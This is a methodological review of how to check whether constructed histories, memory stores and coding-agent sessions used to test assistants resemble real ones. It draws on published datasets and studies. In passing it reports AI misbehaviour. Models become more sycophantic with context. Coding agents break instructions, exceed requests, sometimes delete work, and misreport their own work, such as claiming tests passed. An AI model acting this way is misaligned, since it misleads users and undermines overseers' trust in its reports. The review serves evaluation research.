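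The real speakers expressed more varied emotions than LoCoMo's agents, showed less empathy and differed more from one another. Lee and colleagues present LoCoMo's scores as charts and give no statistical distance between the two sets, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. The scores they list for the real speakers in eight of the ten conversations make the comparison look less reliable.

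The ten participants formed three separate groups, one of four people and two of three, and nobody talked to anyone outside their own group. Averaging the listed scores by group gives:

| Group | Emotion diversity | Emotion stability | Empathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four people | 1.24 | 0.62 | 3.04 |
| Three people | 2.46 | 0.31 | 1.64 |
| Three people | 2.45 | 0.32 | 1.24 |

The group of four has low diversity and high empathy, as Lee and colleagues say generated conversations do. Its most varied speaker scores 1.53 on diversity, lower than the least varied speaker in the other two groups, who scores 2.08. Much of the variation among the real speakers is therefore between this group and the other two.

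With only three groups, the averages are almost useless as targets for a constructed set. Treating the groups as independent observations gives a 95% confidence interval for average emotion diversity of about 0.3 to 3.8, which covers nearly the whole scale. Ten conversations are too few to establish how varied messages are on average, among young Americans or anyone else. They can still show that real pairs differ greatly, and that a constructed set in which all speakers sound alike is probably wrong.

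Lee and colleagues have even weaker evidence for their claim that real conversations gradually build intimacy, whereas generated ones often start at a high level. Of the 16 trends they list for real speakers, 5 rise, 10 fall and 1 is flat. The steepest rise is 0.001 per session, or about 0.02 over three weeks.

Persona stability is how far a speaker's style stays the same with different partners or over time. Each participant had two partners, so Lee and colleagues could compare the same person in two conversations. For the six people with scores for both, emotion diversity differed by only 0.16 on average. Intimacy changed more with the partner. One woman's rose slightly during one conversation and fell slightly during the other. However, people talked only within their own group, so a stable personal style is hard to separate from a style the group shared. The comparison also covers only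 the real speakers. The claim that language models vary too little is based on how alike LoCoMo's agents are, not on whether one agent would change with a new partner.

*REALTALK* tested whether a model could stand in for a real speaker by continuing their conversation. Adding more of the person's history to the prompt did not help, but training the model on their other conversation did. After training, the model's agreement with the real speaker on whether a message asked a clarifying or follow-up question rose from 0.40 to 0.62, and its average error on empathy fell from 1.80 to 1.24. The overlap in wording stayed at 0.14, so the model picked up some of the person's manner but was no better at predicting what they would write.

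### Measuring topic drift

Lee and colleagues report 6 to 8 topics per conversation, but their text describes the same range as the number of times people revisited topics. Neither count measures how the subject changed from day to day.

To measure topic drift, divide the conversation into windows of equal length, such as 20 turns or one day. An embedding model turns each window into a list of numbers, e, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The drift at a lag of k windows is the average distance between windows that are k apart:

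D(k) = average over i of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eᵢ₊ₖ)],

where cos is the cosine similarity, equal to 1 for lists that point in the same direction. Plotting D(k) against k gives a drift curve, and the tester compares the curves for the constructed and real sets.

Suppose two people each talk to someone for six days about a job, a flat and a dog. The first spends two days on each subject: job, job, flat, flat, dog, dog. The second changes subject every day: job, flat, dog, job, flat, dog. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can count the distance between two days as 0 if they share a subject and 1 otherwise.

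| Days apart | First conversation | Second conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Each subject takes up a third of both conversations, so the total variation distance between their topic distributions is zero. The average distance between days, over all 15 pairs, is also the same for both, at 0.8. But the second person keeps returning to things they said three days earlier, which is a much harder test of an assistant's memory.

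The comparison also depends on the unit of lag. REALTALK has about one session a day, and the LoCoMo conversation described above has one about every eight days. If the two had the same drift per session, LoCoMo's drift per day would be about an eighth as fast at short lags. Days are probably the better unit for a system that uses dates to decide which memories are out of date, and turns for a system that sees only the text.

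A simpler method measures the distance of each turn from the start of the conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) did this for spoken conversations between people and a language model, and found that people moved further from the opening subject than the model did. In one experimental condition the conversation kept drifting away, and the model later began to move towards the user. In others the conversation gradually returned towards the opening subject. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and the estimates are very uncertain by turns 40 to 60. The difference between speakers is still a good reason to plot them separately, since a constructed history could match the combined curve even if its user drifts too little and its assistant too much.

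### When consistency counts as quality

Researchers who generate conversations often treat topic drift as a fault. *AgenticAI-DialogGen* (Perera, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) started from Multi-Session Chat, a set of conversations that pairs of crowd workers wrote over several sessions. A language model extracted facts and up to three topics from each pair's conversations. Two agents with matching personas then discussed each topic for exactly 30 turns, and another agent checked the result and could send it for rewriting.

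Perera and colleagues measured topic consistency with Self-BLEU, the overlap in short word sequences between the turns of one conversation. The median was about 0.50 for the generated conversations and 0.41 for the human ones. They also computed a flow score, the similarity in meaning between consecutive turns, which had a median of about 0.29 for the generated conversations and 0.14 for the human ones. They treat both differences as improvements. They set out to write conversations about a fixed topic, so they interpret a higher Self-BLEU as less drift rather than unwanted repetition.

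That is reasonable for training data that is supposed to stay on topic. In a realism check, a difference of 0.09 is a mismatch whichever set has the higher score. A history that never leaves its subject may be easier for an assistant to follow, so a test on such histories could overstate how well the assistant handles real ones.

The automatic quality check made this mismatch worse. Average Self-BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 40.5 for the human conversations, 43.2 for generated ones without the check and 50.3 with it, so the check more than tripled the gap. The gap in flow also grew, from 12 to 18 points, but the gap in reading ease shrank, from 14 points below the human score to 2 points below. A tester who filters constructed states for quality should repeat the feature checks afterwards.

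Part of the gap arises because each human conversation is a whole session, which can cover several subjects, while each generated conversation covers a single topic by design. The generated conversations are also longer (30 turns, compared with an average of about 13 per session in Multi-Session Chat), and Self-BLEU tends to rise with more turns to match. Joining each pair's generated conversations and cutting both sets to the same length would give a fairer comparison.

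Naturalness ratings would not have revealed the problem. Four researchers rated the human conversations 98.8 out of 100 for naturalness and the generated ones 97.1, but for topic consistency they rated the human conversations 64.1 and the generated ones 97.8.

### Features that change with position

A simulated user's messages can have the right distribution of lengths overall and still change length in the wrong way during a conversation. Suppose a real user's messages average 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10 words in five successive parts of a conversation, and a simulated user's average 30, 20, 20, 10 and 10. The two sets of numbers are identical, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero, but the real user builds up to the longest messages gradually, while the simulated user starts with them.

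In *CounselTraj*, Qi and Inaba (2026) found roughly this difference in counselling. They divided each dialogue into five equal stages and compared the client's average message length in each stage with the average for the whole dialogue. Messages grew longer and then shorter in two datasets with human clients, but generally shrank from the beginning in the synthetic datasets. The synthetic dialogues were also shorter, averaging 6 to 18 turns, compared with 36 to 38 for the human-collected ones.

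A language model also labelled what clients were doing in each message. Backchannels are brief signals of attention such as "mm-hm".

| Share of client messages | KokoroChat (human) | AnnoMI (human) | PsyDial-D4 (rewritten client) | Four synthetic sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answers | 16.5% | 15.1% | 5.7% | 1.2–3.0% |
| Backchannels | 8.8% | 12.4% | 0.2% | 0–0.02% |
| Resistance | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.1–0.8% |
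| Positive emotion | 2.7% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 5.3–11.0% |

The PsyDial-D4 column is the most informative. According to *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), PsyDial keeps the real counsellors' turns and uses language models to rewrite the clients' turns. Its dialogues are as long as the human ones, but its clients rarely give short answers, are more positive than real clients, and write less as the session goes on. A dialogue can therefore have a realistic length and real counsellor turns but still have unrealistic client turns.

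Trained counsellors play both counsellor and client in KokoroChat, and AnnoMI consists of professional demonstrations. Real clients may be more hesitant than people acting out a session for colleagues or students.

To correct the synthetic dialogues, Qi and Inaba trained a planner on KokoroChat. The planner writes a sequence of moves for client and counsellor, such as a short answer or an open question, and a language model expands the sequence into a full dialogue. The mix of moves in the plans was close to KokoroChat's, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.026, but only 57.7% of the moves in the finished dialogues matched the plans. The planner also learned only from long, highly rated sessions, so it would not reproduce the sessions that went badly.

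Another comparison shows that a realistic mix of moves is not enough if the moves don't suit the client's problem. When the language model worked from a plan made for a different dialogue, the moves were equally realistic as a group, but judge models rated the results 3.41 out of 5, against 4.24 with the right plan. These ratings measure quality, so they don't establish that the better dialogues were more like real sessions. Psychology students who compared some of them with dialogues from professional books preferred the book dialogues in 46% of judgments and the generated ones in 28%, with the rest tied.

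### From conversations between people to use of an assistant

The reference conversations in these comparisons are all between people, but a language model writes one side of an assistant's history. Only the user's side has to resemble a person, and the assistant's side should resemble the product under test, including any excessive empathy. REALTALK's rates of empathy and intimacy are poor targets even for the user's side, because users have little reason to ask an assistant about its weekend or to build a friendship by trading personal stories.

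Conversations with AI assistants are also shorter than those in REALTALK and LoCoMo. Most conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are a single prompt and reply, which leaves no room for drift. Most drift therefore happens between conversations, and measuring it requires data that link one person's conversations over time. Lee and colleagues' overview of datasets includes two multi-session collections of human–AI conversations, MemoryBank and LongMemEval, but language models simulated both.

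Researchers use LoCoMo to test assistants' memory anyway. *RecMem* (2026) notes that LoCoMo's dialogues are unlike standard interactions between a user and an agent, but still evaluates a memory system with 1,540 questions about the same ten conversations.

Real conversations with an assistant can serve as a reference even for sensitive subjects. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of how models handle high-risk mental health conversations, compares its simulated patients' messages with 50 voice conversations between real users and an AI system called Amanda. It measures embedding distances between individual turns, so the comparison can show whether the patients say realistic things but not whether they say them in a realistic order.

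A tester can still apply these methods to a product's logs by plotting drift curves for its users, dividing long sessions into fifths, and comparing the same user across different tasks, as Lee and colleagues compared the same person with different partners. The subject of a history can also affect the model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far the internal activity of three open models moved away from their usual assistant character. It moved most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed stable in coding. A constructed history that ends on the wrong subject could therefore put the model in an unrepresentative state before the test begins.

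*REALTALK* also shows that testers who replace a long history with a memory store can get very different results. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions about the three-week conversations, giving it either the full text or only a list of key events written by annotators. On questions that required combining several sessions, its accuracy was 52% with the full text and 27% with the list. On questions about time, it was 74% with the full text and 50% with the list.

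## Memory stores: real ChatGPT entries, stale facts and contradictions

A tester who fills a memory store must decide how many entries to write, what they are about, and how many should be out of date. The public chat collections contain no memory entries, so the evidence has to come from users of a product with memory. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*.

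The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Eighty people recruited through Prolific used this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories, which they donated to the researchers. Each participant needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Fifty-eight were men. Twenty-seven lived in the United States, and most of the rest lived in Europe.

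The researchers then looked for memory entries in the conversation records. ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool named "bio", which returns the message "model set context updated". The researchers searched for this message and traced it back to the call, which contains the text of the entry, and to the user message just before it. They found entries for 65 of the 80 people, with about 32 each.

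That figure is the number of times ChatGPT saved something, which can differ from the number of entries in a store at any one time. The same tool also updates and deletes entries, and users can delete them too, so someone with 32 saves may have only 20 entries left. Conversations that users deleted before requesting their data are presumably missing, along with any saves in them, which would make the figure too low.

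### What real entries contain

Users rarely ask for these entries. Dash and colleagues searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, or 4%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined a second donated collection, from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that ChatGPT saved over 95% of entries without an explicit request. Both studies relied on lists of trigger words, so both would miss a request phrased in an unexpected way. Still, a tester who fills a store with what they imagine someone would ask an assistant to remember is imitating the rare kind of entry.

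Language models labelled what the entries in the first collection contain:

| Content | Share of entries | Share of people with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data as the GDPR defines it, such as a name | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health information | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information, such as wishes and feelings | 52% | 97% |

The labels for the first two rows are rough, since they matched the researchers' own labels only 74% of the time, compared with 93% for psychological information. Most of the psychological information is wishes, preferences and goals, which appear in about 38% of all entries.

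A tester needs the figures for people as well as for entries, because a constructed set can match the share of entries in the second row and still put specially protected data in too many users' stores. Suppose every constructed store has 32 entries, each with an independent 7% chance of containing such data. Then 1 − 0.93³², or about 90%, of the stores would have at least one such entry, compared with 54% of real people. Part of this gap arises because some people have far fewer than 32 entries, and part is probably because some people often discuss their health with ChatGPT and others never do.

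Many real entries also don't record lasting facts about the user. One says that the user is preparing for a job interview, and another that they are exploring an idea of Schopenhauer's. A third gives the new occupation of what appears to be a fictional character, and a fourth describes a change to the user's model of a legislature. Constructed stores that consist of tidy biographical facts would lack entries like these.

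Some entries go beyond what the user said. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. When GPT-4o compared each entry with the user's messages and earlier memories, it rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Some of the unsupported entries probably came from uploaded files, which GPT-4o did not have access to. A tester who constructs a history and a matching store should still let a few entries go beyond the history, as ChatGPT's do.

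Dash and colleagues will not release the 2,050 entries, because they are too sensitive, and will delete them within three years. Outside testers can therefore use only the published percentages for comparison, unless they collect new donations.

### What donated entries leave out

Donated entries may also be only part of what a product retains. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested this on five commercial products. They invented two users with 83 personal details each and mentioned the details in ordinary conversations with each product. They then deleted the chat history but kept the saved memories. To look for the details, they read the page where users can see their memories, asked what the product remembered, and asked about each detail separately.

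ChatGPT's memory page showed 39.8% of the details, the general question recovered 31.3%, and the separate questions recovered about 71%. All three methods together recovered 80.7%, about twice as much as the memory page alone. The invented details were unusual enough that lucky guesses are unlikely to explain these results.

Averaged over the five products, the separate questions revealed 21 percentage points more than the memory page, but the products differed widely. The gap was 31 points for ChatGPT, 10 for Replika and zero for Claude, while Gemini and Copilot showed no entries at all after these conversations. The study covers only two invented users with free accounts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

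The donated entries come from tool call records, not the memory page, and Jarin and colleagues did not compare the two. The tool calls might include the hidden details, or ChatGPT might keep those details somewhere else. OpenAI has also introduced "dreaming", a background process that Zaman and Hoque describe as building memory from many conversations at once. If this process makes no tool call within a conversation, the method Dash and colleagues used would miss everything it saves. The donated entries are best treated as a partial record of what ChatGPT saved under an older design.

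The hidden part matters less when a tester writes the store into the model's prompt, because the tester then knows exactly what the model received. But the result is for a model given that text, and the real product may supply more. If a tester instead builds up a store inside the product, the test is realistic, but nobody outside the company can list what the store contains.

Reusing an account makes this worse. After Jarin and colleagues deleted the history and memories and waited 48 hours, 26.7% of ChatGPT's answers to the separate questions still revealed the right detail, compared with 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini. Each constructed state in a commercial product should have a new account, or details from one invented user may turn up in the test of the next.

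### Comparing stores feature by feature

The feature checks described earlier also work for memory stores. Wasserstein distance can compare the number of entries per store, words per entry and the age of entries in days, while total variation distance can compare subjects such as work, health or hobbies. A two-sample test should shuffle whole stores rather than single entries, because the 2,050 entries come from only 65 people.

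The donated records include the time of each message, so researchers can calculate how old each entry was on the day of the donation. In a constructed store, the tester has to choose the dates. If every entry has the same date, the store will have the wrong mix of fresh and old facts, even if every sentence is realistic.

Contradictions and stale entries are harder to compare because they depend on how entries relate to one another and to the user's life. The two overlap but are different. If a store says that someone lives in Seattle and also that they live in Portland, it contains a contradiction, and one of the entries is probably stale. If they have moved to Portland but never mentioned it, the Seattle entry is stale and contradicts nothing. (A speaker whose tone varies from one partner to another, which is a matter of persona stability, has not contradicted themselves either.)

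### Why contradiction counts mislead

A store with n entries has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, any of which could be a contradiction. With 50 entries there are 1,225 pairs, so a language model that wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs will report about 12 contradictions in a store that has none.

Suppose real stores of this size contain three contradictions on average, constructed ones contain one, and the detector finds 90% of them. It will flag about 14.9 pairs in a real store (2.7 correctly and 12.2 wrongly) and 13.1 in a constructed one. The real store has three times as many contradictions but only about 14% more flagged pairs, and about 7% of the flagged pairs in the constructed store are actual contradictions.

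Size causes a second problem. With 100 entries there are 4,950 pairs, and the same detector produces about 50 false contradictions, so doubling the entries roughly quadruples the count. The contradiction rate, which is the share of pairs that contradict each other, corrects for the number of pairs but not for the false positives. If the true rate is π, the detector finds a share s of the true contradictions and it wrongly flags a share f of the other pairs, then the observed rate is

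r = sπ + f(1 − π), so π = (r − f) / (s − f).

This correction works only if the tester knows f precisely. If the tester assumes 1% and the true value is 1.1%, the estimate for a store of 50 entries is too high by more than one contradiction, which is as large as the number being measured. Checking the flagged pairs by hand is safer, and 13 pairs per store is manageable. The tester also needs to check a random sample of unflagged pairs, because the detector may miss different kinds of contradiction in real and constructed stores.

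Comparing only entries on the same subject also helps. If the 50 entries cover ten subjects with five entries each, there are only 100 pairs to check, and a 1% error rate gives one false contradiction. But this misses contradictions between subjects, such as an entry about cycling to work every day and one about a broken leg.

The number of contradictions also depends on the memory software. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system called LightMem on histories in which a later statement invalidates an earlier one. When the new information arrived, the old fact was among the three closest existing entries in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of these old entries for updating. The rest stayed in the store beside their replacements. A product that overwrites old entries would produce fewer contradictions from the same conversations, so a reference set from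 one product is a poor guide to another.

### A simple model of staleness

Stale entries can affect a model's answers even when the correct fact is present. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (*When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, 2026) gave two small models four numbered statements and a question, and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.

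The effect is probably smaller for facts about users. In the experiment, the outdated statements were often true in the real world and the newer ones false (one said that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the models' general knowledge supported the wrong answer.

To choose a realistic number of stale entries, a tester can start from how often facts change. Suppose a fact changes at a constant rate of λ times a year. An entry that is a years old is still correct with probability e^(−λa). If entries are spread evenly over the past T years, the expected share of stale entries is the average over all ages:

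stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

For facts that change once every two years on average, λ is 0.5. With entries from the past year, T is 1 and the stale share is 1 − 0.393/0.5, or about 21%, so a store of 50 entries would contain about 11 stale ones. With entries from the past two years, the stale share rises to 37%.

The model assumes that every entry was true when saved, that all facts change at the same rate, that a fact never changes back, and that neither the user nor the product removes or corrects anything. It also assumes that the chance of a change is unrelated to why the product saved the entry, which is doubtful because people often mention their flat when they are about to leave it. The rate of once in two years is an example rather than a measured value.

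The stale share can change a great deal when some facts change faster than others. If half the facts never change and the other half change once a year on average, the average rate is the same as before, but the stale share falls to 18%. If instead a quarter of entries are about short-lived matters, such as preparing for an interview, and stay true for a month on average, while the rest change once every two years, about 92% of the short-lived entries are stale and the share for the whole store is 39%. The mix of subjects can therefore matter as much as the age of the store.

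A rate of stale or contradictory entries measured in real stores would be better than any of these figures. The two studies of donated entries set out to measure privacy risks and users' control, and Dash and colleagues do not report how many entries were stale or contradicted each other. Their figure of 4% for unsupported or contradicted entries comes from comparing each entry with what the user had written when ChatGPT saved it. Zaman and Hoque do describe one way that entries become stale. ChatGPT turns temporary symptoms into permanent traits, and the entries remain after the symptoms pass.

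Researchers could measure the missing rate fairly easily by asking people who donate their entries to mark which are still true. If the true rate were 21%, about 400 independent entries would be enough to estimate it to within four percentage points. The study would need more in practice, because someone who has just moved and changed jobs will have many stale entries at once.

### Tests that plant difficult entries

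Some tests are deliberately unrealistic in their proportions. *STALE* has 400 scenarios, and in every one a later statement implicitly makes an earlier one invalid. In one example, the user says that they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, that they have broken a leg. The researchers placed the two statements among unrelated conversations, up to about 150,000 tokens in all, and removed anything else that might update the fact.

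Each scenario has three queries, 1,200 in total. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, for example by requesting a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that depends on the new fact, such as a commuting plan for the week. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models tested, answering 55.2% of the queries correctly. When the later statement concerned the same attribute as the earlier one, such as where the user lives, the model answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of the queries that assumed the old fact.

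How often Gemini would fail in use also depends on how often a stale entry affects a request, so the 44.8% failure rate doesn't measure that. If 2% of real requests depended on a stale fact, and all of them were ordinary requests of the third kind, on which Gemini failed 37% of the time, it would fail on about 0.7% of all requests (0.02 × 37%). If those requests instead took the old fact for granted, Gemini would fail on 78% of them. Real users presumably have little reason to ask an assistant whether they still cycle to work, so giving the three kinds of request equal weight makes sense for finding weaknesses but not for estimating the failure rate in use.

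*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further and searched for memory stores that cause failures. A language model wrote a small store and a request, then varied both. Another model judged how badly three target models failed on each version, and the search continued from the versions that caused the worst failures. The researchers tested the top results on three more models. They also used a language model to add harmless entries, bringing each store to between 4 and 16 entries. People then checked that every store was plausible.

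The finished benchmark has 200 cases that test whether a model brings up irrelevant memories, 200 that test whether it agrees with the user's stored beliefs, and 100 in which it should use the memories. The last group prevents a model from scoring well by ignoring memory. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% on the irrelevant-memory cases and 97% on the agreement cases.

These rates depend on the search as well as the models. If one in every 1,000 plausible combinations of store and request makes a model fail, a search that keeps only those combinations will produce a benchmark with a failure rate near 100%. The human check doesn't correct this, because it shows only that such a user could exist, not how many there are.

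The search is useful for a capability test because a developer who wants to compare two models or fix a weakness needs failures, and finding 200 of them by random sampling at that rate would take about 200,000 attempts. To estimate the failure rate in deployment from these results, a tester would have to weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in real use, and neither benchmark provides those weights. A feature check against real stores would reject both sets of cases, but that would not be a defect in either benchmark.

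### Sycophancy with real and synthetic context

The remaining question is whether synthetic context affects a model as real context does. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared their effects on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or reflect their views back to them. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini in place of their usual one. Each student's messages went into a single continuous conversation. The students averaged 90 messages over 10 days of use, and the conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens.

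The researchers then asked five models for personal advice in ten situations adapted from Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the responses, and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered with no context and with three kinds of context. The first was a student's real conversation. The second was a memory profile that a language model had extracted from that conversation, plus an instruction to personalise the answer. The third was a random series of synthetic conversations from UltraChat, which was generated by ChatGPT. The series was cut to the same length as the student's conversation. UltraChat consists of factual questions and writing tasks and contains no information about any particular user.

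For three of the models, the study gives the change for every kind of context, in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations | Memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no significant change |

Strictly, each change applies to students who were neither men nor liberal, because the regression adjusts separately for other groups. But none of those adjustments was significant.

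For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, the synthetic conversations had nearly the same effect as real ones, although a discriminator could presumably have told them apart immediately. The increase with real conversations may therefore come largely from the presence of a long text, whoever wrote it. The Llama result is less reliable because the researchers excluded the contexts that led the model to produce nonsense, which were 55% of the synthetic ones and 38% of the real ones. Its two columns therefore cover different and possibly unusual selections of contexts.

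For some models, the form of the context mattered much more than whether it was real. Gemini's rate rose by 45 points with a memory profile and by 12 with the conversation from which the profile came. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 33 and 2 points. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. The larger increases with profiles could come from the profile, the instruction to personalise, or both, because Jain and colleagues always used them together. They had to build the profiles themselves because commercial memory features are not available through the APIs they used.

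The study supports using generated conversations in place of real ones for this behaviour in two models. It didn't test a synthetic memory profile, so it doesn't show whether an invented memory store would have the same effect as a real one. Adding that condition would take little work, and it would be the most useful extension for anyone who constructs memory stores, given how much the real profiles changed the results.

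A second experiment measured perspective sycophancy, in which a model frames information to suit the user's outlook. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on ten political topics with and without access to a student's real conversation, and the students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their views. Access to the conversation made no significant difference on its own, but ratings rose with how accurately the model could infer the student's politics from it. When the model inferred the student's views very accurately, ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini than when it inferred nothing.

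The researchers did not try synthetic conversations here, but UltraChat's could hardly have had this effect, because they contain no user whose politics a model could infer. A constructed state for testing this behaviour needs a realistic amount of evidence about the user's views. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude's in 45%, so even two weeks of real use often left their views unclear to the models. A store that opens with "the user is a committed conservative" would make the user's views far easier to infer than most of these students' views were.

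## Corrections and failures in coding-agent sessions: SWE-chat and SynAE

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project. Each edit or command is a tool call. Anyone who constructs a history of such work has to decide how often the user objects to what the agent did. Correction density is the share of user turns that correct, reject or interrupt the agent's work.

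*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides real coding-agent sessions that can serve as a reference set. It was first released in April 2026 and by September had grown to almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The sessions come from open-source developers who installed Entire, a tool that stores session transcripts alongside the project's code. Entire also records which lines of each commit (a saved set of changes) the agent wrote. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

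### What counts as a correction

The session log marks interruptions, so they are easy to find. A small language model (Qwen3.5-9B) gave every other prompt one of four labels, based on the session up to that point.

| Label | What the user does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Redirects the agent, supplies missing information or changes the requirements | "you changed the wrong file" |
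| Rejection | Refuses or reverses the work without saying what to do instead | "undo that" |
| Failure report | Says that the result doesn't work | "it's still crashing" |
| No pushback | Asks a question or moves on | "now add a login page" |

In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, so they objected in about half of turns.

The definition of pushback is so broad that a user who writes "actually, let's do X instead" counts as correcting the agent, even if the agent had done exactly what they asked. The model's labels are also unreliable. Two people agreed on whether the user was pushing back in 94% of prompts, but the model matched the agreed human labels on only 79%. If 21% of its labels are wrong, the true rate of pushback could be as low as 25% (if every error is a false alarm) or as high as 67% (if every error is a missed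 pushback). Running the same classifier on the constructed histories helps only if it makes each kind of error as often on them as on the real sessions.

Pushback was about equally common whether the agent or the user wrote most of the code, but it varied with the subject, reaching 74% for work on user interfaces. A constructed set about interface design that matched the overall 50% would have too few corrections.

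### Session length and who writes the code

Most coding sessions are short. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted the user's messages in 20,574 sessions. The median was 5 for command-line agents and 3 for those built into a code editor, and the 95th percentiles were 59 and 25. Among command-line agents, the median ranged from 1 for OpenAI's Codex to 8 for OpenCode. SWE-chat sessions average about 13 prompts, well above these medians, because a minority of very long sessions raises the average.

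A single coding session of 200 turns would therefore be more than three times as long as the 95th percentile. But SWE-chat's sessions come from only 589 users, an average of about 30 sessions and 390 prompts each, so a tester can join one developer's sessions into a long history. The public chat collections rarely allow this. A few heavy users probably account for much of that average. About 16% of the sessions come from the project where Entire's developers build their tool.

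A constructed set should also match how real sessions divide the work between user and agent. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code. In 25%, it wrote none and did things like explaining code and tracking down errors. Both contributed in the remaining 34%. A constructed set in which the agent writes 55% of the code in every session would match the real average of 55%, but its total variation distance from the real sessions over these three categories would be 0.66, because two-thirds of the real sessions are at one extreme or the other.

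These shares also change quickly. Sessions in which the agent writes nearly everything made up under 20% of the total in February 2026 and over 50% in recent months. The overall share of 41% matches neither period, so the most recent sessions are the better reference set for a tester who wants to imitate current use.

### Seven kinds of failure

To find out what developers were objecting to, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each session and extract episodes in which the developer's pushback showed that the agent had departed from what the developer said or meant. A second pass discarded 46% of these as unsupported by the transcript, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers accepted 93% of a sample of 200. An episode can have more than one label, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

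| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
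| Ran malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Fewer than one in ten command-line episodes are labeled as faulty code, though someone inventing a failed coding session would probably start there. Much more often, the agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer has told it not to, or claims that tests passed when they didn't.

Only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, in 5.5% the developer took over, and in 3.0% the agent corrected itself. The pushback share is high partly because an episode counts only if the developer objected, which excludes mistakes the agent noticed and fixed first. For the other 90.7% of episodes, the transcript doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problem, since developers report failures more readily than they confirm successes. A constructed history in which the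 user thanks the agent after every repair would be unlike most real ones.

About 90% of the episodes only took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust, and just 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting uncommitted work. A realistic sample would almost never contain such an accident, so a tester who wants to know how an agent behaves after one will have to write it into the history deliberately.

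This study takes 5,785 of its sessions from SWE-chat's first release. They make up 28% of all the study's sessions and about 69% of its command-line sessions. The study's other sessions come from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories as files. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two studies about command-line agents would only weakly confirm either one's findings.

Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 user turns on the command line, while Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 46 of every 100 turns. The first figure is lower partly because one episode can contain several objections, changes of mind don't count as episodes, and the second pass removed nearly half of the candidates. The extraction doesn't seem to have missed much, since reviewers rated its coverage at 1.77 out of 2 on a sample of 30 sessions. A tester could defend a correction density of 5%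 or 50% with published figures from overlapping data, so a shared definition matters even more here than for turn counts.

### Sessions that developers don't publish

Both logging tools cover only people who chose to install them and put the results in a public repository. This leaves out company code and most people who would be embarrassed to publish their sessions. Developers who know anyone can read the transcript may also complain more politely, or less often, than they would in private.

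SWE-chat lacks some failures even from the developers who take part. Entire publishes a transcript only when the developer commits work, so a session leaves no record if the developer gives up and discards everything. Language models rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned this way and scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6.

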